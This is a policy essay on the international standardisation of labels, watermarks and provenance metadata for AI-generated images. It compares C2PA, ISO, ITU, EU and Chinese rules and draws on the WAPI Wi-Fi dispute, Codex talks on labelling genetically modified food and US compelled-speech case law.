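Agreement on a single watermarking technique is unlikely and might be unwise, since attackers would then have only one target. Viewers mainly need a way to find the right detector, and regulators need a common test of whether a mark survives editing. The companies that own the detectors would have to agree to both. Google has objected to compulsory public detectors, but the EU's Code already requires signatories to connect their detectors, so a shared way to query them may emerge in Europe first. Chinese companies have less reason to join because China does not require watermarks.

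Lists of trusted signers are more political. C2PA decides which companies may issue certificates that its validators trust. One of them, the New York company Tauth Labs (2026), announced its approval in January. The EU already supervises issuers of electronic signatures under its own law, and China is unlikely to let a foreign industry group decide whose signatures count. But a single global list is unnecessary. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep their own list of the authorities that vouch for websites, and most websites work in every browser because the lists overlap heavily. Governments could likewise agree on security criteria for issuers and still decide for themselves whom to admit.

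A common design for the visible label would require agreement between the European Commission, China's cyberspace regulator and their counterparts in countries such as India and South Korea. The Commission prefers the letters "AI", China wants Chinese characters of a minimum size, and no major standards project is trying to reconcile them. ITU's *Technical paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* sorts existing work into provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking, none of which concerns a label's appearance. Countries might keep their own labels even if a good common symbol existed. ISO has standardised the green running figure for emergency exits, yet most American buildings still have signs with the word "EXIT".

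The hardest rules to bring together are those on the legal trigger, the event that makes a label compulsory. The EU requires a visible label when somebody publishes a deep fake or certain kinds of text. China requires one when a generator produces the content, and California does not require one at all. ISO could help lawyers compare the rules by defining "synthetic" or "altered", but legislatures would have to change their laws to align the triggers or exempt an art gallery. None of the three has proposed adopting another's trigger.

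### Who decides in each forum

| Forum | Who decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Voluntary international standards |
| ITU | Governments, though companies take part in technical work | Voluntary recommendations |
| AMAS | Standards organisations and industry groups, by consensus | Surveys and advice |
| CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | National bodies, for standards that the Commission requests | European standards |
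| TC260 | Chinese officials, companies and researchers | National standards, which the government can make mandatory |
| C2PA | A steering committee, mostly of companies | An industry specification and a list of trusted issuers |

ISO has 170 national members, and Estonia's vote counts as much as China's. But much of the influence comes before the vote, from the experts who write the text and the secretariat that organises the committee's work. According to *The R&D Support System for Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Wang, 2026), the US member of ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), runs the secretariat of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. This gives the United States only limited control over AI labels, because the C2PA text belongs to a different ISO committee, on document formats, and JPEG has its own group. A country that wants to shape all of this work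 has to send experts to several committees.

The ITU gives governments more control. It has 194 member states, and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations also take part. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that governments at a three-week conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026, agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable" use of AI and to support international AI standards. The announced priorities do not mention content labels.

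There is disagreement about how far the ITU's authority should extend. Before the conference, the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) warned that governments might use the meeting to expand the ITU's role in internet standards, which engineers and companies mostly write elsewhere. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 governments present signed the final texts, but that the ITU's closing announcement did not make clear how they had resolved the disagreement. Governments that distrust a coalition of technology companies may prefer the ITU, while the companies prefer the coalition because they distrust the ITU.

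The collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity standards (AMAS) was meant to bring these groups together. It grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants concluded that content credentials would have to work "across all devices and platforms", according to the ITU. ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* puts representatives of the ITU, ISO, IEC, C2PA, JPEG and the IETF, which writes internet protocols, in charge of it. They map existing standards, look for gaps and give governments a place to discuss how their policies fit the standards. AMAS acts only by consensus and only gives advice, so it cannot adopt a standard or settle a disagreement between its members.

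In Europe, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write the harmonised standards for the AI Act. They missed the Commission's April 2025 target for the first set, even though they had to satisfy only one legislature. Their current programme covers high-risk systems rather than labels. However, long-standing agreements let CEN and CENELEC adopt ISO and IEC texts, so they could turn a finished ISO standard on metadata into a European one with little extra work.

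China's internet regulator, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, proposed the labelling standard GB 45438-2025 and has authority over it, according to SESEC's *China Issued New Mandatory National Standard and Measures* (2025). SESEC, a project that represents European standards organisations in China, mentions only one source for the standard, a Chinese standard for encoding characters. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, also prepares the country's positions for the joint ISO and IEC committee on information security. Its members could therefore help to write an international format as well as the national one, but the joint committee is not considering the C2PA text.

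C2PA can move faster than the official bodies because a few companies run it. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, notes that outsiders can follow the work in a public repository. But a government that dislikes the result cannot vote against it. Official bodies give more countries a say but work more slowly, so C2PA will probably keep setting the technical agenda while ISO decides which parts of it to endorse.

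### What the United States, the EU and China want

The Trump administration treats AI standards as a contest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised to use American influence in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence" (quoted in ANSI, *White House Releases New AI Action Plan*, 2025). According to Just Security, the administration also used the plan to accuse China of trying to shape international codes of conduct for AI.

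The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar ambition. Its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March 2026, lists one aim as positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". NIST still wants companies to lead, and its *Standards Update* (2026) promised in June to champion an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach". This approach fits C2PA well, since companies write its specification and can choose whether to use it, but it does not fit an international standard written so that governments can make labels compulsory.

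The EU wants other countries to move towards its rules. In a May 2026 resolution, the European Parliament proposed a global minimum of protection against the most serious AI risks, with a smaller coalition of like-minded countries going further. It also called for a WTO working group on AI. This suggests that the EU would rather agree first with countries such as South Korea and Canada than wait for China and the United States.

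China presents itself as the defender of the official international standards bodies. The action plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 supports work through the ITU, ISO and IEC and calls for compatible standards, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The same day, China proposed a new global organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. But PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports that the plan also calls for "respect for national sovereignty". China could therefore support an international metadata format and still require its own field in every file.

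ISO, IEC and the ITU tried to show a common purpose at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO said beforehand in *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) that more than 300 participants from 65 countries would attend. ITU later reported about 270 participants from 49 countries in *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026).

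The three organisations issued a Seoul Statement with four commitments: to consider AI's effects on society when writing standards, to study how standards and human rights interact, to involve a wider range of people, and to work with companies on training. The statement does not mention labels, watermarks or provenance, it sets no deadlines, and no government signed it. It shows that the three organisations are willing to cooperate, as they already did in running AMAS.

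### The Wi-Fi standard that China shelved

China has tried before to impose its own technical standard on products that the rest of the world built differently. In May 2003 it issued two national standards for wireless network security and made them compulsory from 1 December. They required an encryption system called WAPI (Wireless LAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Manufacturers elsewhere used the Wi-Fi standards of the IEEE, a US-based engineering association, which was finishing a new security standard called 802.11i.

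China disclosed the encryption algorithm only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, as Eastwood told a conference of American standards experts in 2004. Redmond Channel Partner's *Chinas Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006) puts their number at eleven. A foreign company that wanted to sell wireless equipment in China would have had to work with one of these manufacturers, and so show its designs to a competitor.

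*Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), presented at the same conference, describes the campaign against the rule. Rollins worked for an American technology trade association that took part. The industry first held technical talks with the Chinese authorities, who in November 2003 delayed the deadline to June 2004. In early 2004 the industry asked the US government for help. That March, the secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. They argued that no other country required a specific encryption standard for ordinary consumers, and that forcing foreign companies into joint ventures appeared to breach China's WTO commitments.

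Intel and Broadcom, whose chips were in many wireless devices, said they would not make equipment that complied with China's wireless encryption rule, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004). The United States had not started a WTO case, but Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April. On 21 April, after a day of trade talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi announced that China would delay the rule indefinitely.

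China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. In October 2005 it submitted a revised version to ISO for a fast-track vote, while ISO's members were also considering 802.11i. Only 22% supported WAPI, while 86% supported 802.11i, according to documents described by InformationWeek. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* instead reports that eight of 25 members supported WAPI, which would still have been far too few for approval.

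In explaining their votes, some national bodies objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors, had not disclosed some of the algorithms, and had made it incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. Several still hoped to combine the two, and New Zealand's body thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions later. Members also complained about intense lobbying during the five-month ballot.

The Chinese group behind WAPI called the result "unacceptable". It accused the IEEE of misleading the voters, said it had 49 pieces of evidence, and blamed Intel's dominance, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. By then 22 companies, including Lenovo, Huawei and China's four big telecoms operators, had formed an alliance to promote WAPI at home.

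The ISO vote kept WAPI from becoming a world standard, but it didn't make China give WAPI up. From 2009 the Chinese authorities approved phones with ordinary Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers responded by putting both systems in one device, as Apple soon did with iPhones it sold in China.

China's AIGC field resembles WAPI in that it is a national format for a global technology, a security authority oversees it, and its main rival comes from a group in which American companies are powerful. ISO's members preferred 802.11i because companies already used it in many countries, and they might well prefer C2PA for the same reason.

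But the AIGC field is much less objectionable than WAPI was. China has published the specification, and a foreign company can fill in the seven entries without a Chinese partner or a secret algorithm. American companies also have less to gain from a fight, because most American image generators are not available to the public in mainland China, whereas Intel wanted to sell chips there. A repeat of the 2004 pressure campaign is therefore unlikely. Companies are more likely to support both metadata systems, as the iPhone did with two security systems.

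### Two decades of talks on modified food

Codex, the UN food standards body whose sardine standard decided Peru's case against the EU, had much less success with labels for genetically modified food. It took up the subject in 1993 and ended in 2011 with a text that accepts different national approaches, according to Hemanahally Vishwanatha's *The Codex*.

The central disagreement was about what should trigger a label. Some governments wanted one on any food made with genetic modification. Others wanted one only if the final product contained modified material, as FoodBev's *Codex abandons definition and labelling* explains. Oil from modified soybeans, for example, can be indistinguishable from ordinary soybean oil because refining removes nearly all the DNA and protein, but the EU has required a label on it since 2004. Albert's *New technologies and food labelling* reports that a Codex working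 group identified seven approaches to labelling.

The United States, a large exporter of GM crops, feared that a label would look like a warning. *U.S. Urged to Back GM Labeling Agreement* (Bottemiller, 2010) reports that at a meeting in May 2010 the country pressed for wording under which Codex would not "suggest or imply" that GM foods differed from others, and that it refused a compromise many governments supported. Consumer groups replied that people had a right to know how their food was made, whether or not the food itself was different.

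In May 2011 the Codex labelling committee gave up on a common definition and labelling rules for GMOs. Food Ingredients First's *Codex Abandons Definition and Labelling Work on GMOs* (2011) reports that the committee agreed instead to compile relevant existing Codex texts. The full commission adopted the compilation in July, after the American delegation dropped its opposition.

Both sides could accept the Codex text on GM labelling because it decided so little. According to The Hagstrom Report's *Biotech labeling agreement interpretations differ*, consumer groups celebrated the text and argued that countries could now require GM labels because nobody could bring a trade challenge against a measure based on Codex guidance. That was too optimistic. WTO law gives a measure that follows an international standard only a rebuttable presumption in its favour, and it is hard to follow a text that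 endorses no particular label. In 2016 the US Congress adopted a national disclosure rule that uses the word "bioengineered" and differs from the EU's.

Visible AI labels raise many of the same problems. An AI picture may be impossible to tell from a photograph, so governments again have to decide whether to require a label solely because of how something was made. China's rule for generators comes close to doing this, while the EU's rule for deep fakes also depends on what the picture shows. Advertisers and artists may fear, as American farmers did, that people will read a neutral label as a warning.

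The politics are less one-sided than they were for food, where a powerful exporter at Codex opposed almost any text that would encourage mandatory labels. The EU, China and California all accept that AI companies should disclose something, although the US federal government is sceptical.

Codex also made progress on technical questions. In 2010 it adopted criteria for laboratory methods that detect modified DNA and proteins in food, while its members were still arguing about how to label that food. Governments could likewise agree on a common test for AI watermarks even if they never agree on a common icon.

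### Why agreement might come more easily this time

A few companies build most of the popular image generators, so a handful of engineering decisions could affect most AI pictures. Codex could not rely on so few companies, since millions of farmers and food companies would have had to trace their ingredients. Content Credentials have also spread quickly. In February, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications. TikTok, which joined its steering committee in July, was created by ByteDance, a Chinese company whose domestic apps must follow the Labelling Measures. A group of companies with users under both systems has a commercial reason to make them compatible.

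Market concentration helps less against people who intend to deceive, because they can run a freely available model without its marking code. Large companies also do not always choose the same technique, as the mixture of C2PA metadata, SynthID and simpler fields in today's AI pictures shows. The duplicated work is what matters for trade, however, and a standard that covered most honest users would remove most of it.

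Regulators also copy each other. The EU's Code and California's act influenced one another, and Senator Josh Becker has discussed common standards with officials including France's ambassador for digital affairs. India's duties for platforms resemble China's. The chair of AMAS says the group's new policy paper shows where legal approaches are "beginning to converge" (Sala, in *Building trust in AI-generated media*).

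Sala's optimism is unsurprising, since she leads an organisation whose purpose is convergence. Borrowing an idea also does not give countries a common format. India and China both want metadata with an identifier, but a company cannot assume that one country's identifier will satisfy the other. Copying helps most when regulators write similar performance requirements and leave the format to engineers, as the EU and California have largely done.

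### Why the rules may stay apart

Governments want different things from a label. The EU emphasises preventing deception, while China also wants to know which company produced and distributed a file. Including tracing in a standard to satisfy every government could expose users to surveillance, but leaving it out might make the standard of little use to China.

Governments can still agree on a format when they disagree about its purpose. Border officers can scan passports from almost any country because a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, standardised the machine-readable lines on them. The agency did not have to settle who deserves a passport or what a government does with the data. A metadata standard could work similarly if the entries for tracing were optional, although China would still make them compulsory at home.

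Rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle to agreement on trusted signers than to agreement on a file format. Each country fears that the other would use control of the list of signers to exclude its companies or spy on users. For a file format, neither country has a veto in ISO, so other countries could approve a draft over the objections of either. The loser might then keep its own system alongside the international one, as China did with WAPI.

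Standards bodies are also slow. DIN dates ISO's draft of the C2PA text to January 2025, and the industry specification has changed since then. Attackers can break a watermark in far less time than ISO needs to revise a standard. NIST hopes to shorten the process with "Zero Drafts". It collects comments from companies and others, writes a thorough preliminary text and hands it to a standards organisation. The first one, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), covers documentation about AI systems, not labels, and NIST was still collecting comments in September.

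Standards bodies would do better to standardise only what changes slowly. The structure of a signed record can stay the same for years while companies replace the watermark that leads back to it. A standard can also describe how to run a test and leave the list of attacks to an annex that a smaller group updates. The slow pace of standard-setting is hardly the problem for the visible label, since Codex had eighteen years and still could not agree.

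### Free speech and compelled labels in the United States

The First Amendment limits how far the United States could go in adopting a common visible label. It protects people from being forced to speak as well as censorship, so a court may strike down a law that requires someone to add a message to a picture.

The rules are looser for commercial speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2014 a federal appeals court relied on that case to uphold the same meat labels that the WTO had found discriminatory. A short AI notice on the hotel's advertisement would have a good chance of passing this test.

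A label that only satisfies curiosity is harder to defend. In 1996 another appeals court blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference in the milk, and the court held that consumers' curiosity was not a strong enough reason to compel speech. An AI label is easier to justify on a picture that could deceive people than on an obvious cartoon, where it might only satisfy curiosity, as the milk label did.

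Political satire receives the most protection. A 2024 California law on deceptive election content allowed satirical deepfakes only if they carried a label in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued. The judge found that the label would fill the whole screen of his video and blocked most of the law in October 2024. The judge then struck the law down in August 2025. China's minimum label size, 5% of a picture's shortest side, is far smaller, but an American court could still object to a compulsory label of any size on satire.

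These cases apply less clearly to hidden marks. A company could argue that a compulsory metadata entry is compelled speech too, but a government would find it easier to defend because the entry is factual, does not interrupt the picture, and is seen only by viewers who look for it.

An international standard could put the hidden mark and the visible label in separate parts, so that countries could adopt one without the other. The EU and China could apply both. The United States could require the hidden mark and limit any compulsory label to advertising, where its courts are more tolerant of such requirements. American companies could still add the label voluntarily, since the First Amendment restricts only what the government can force them to do.
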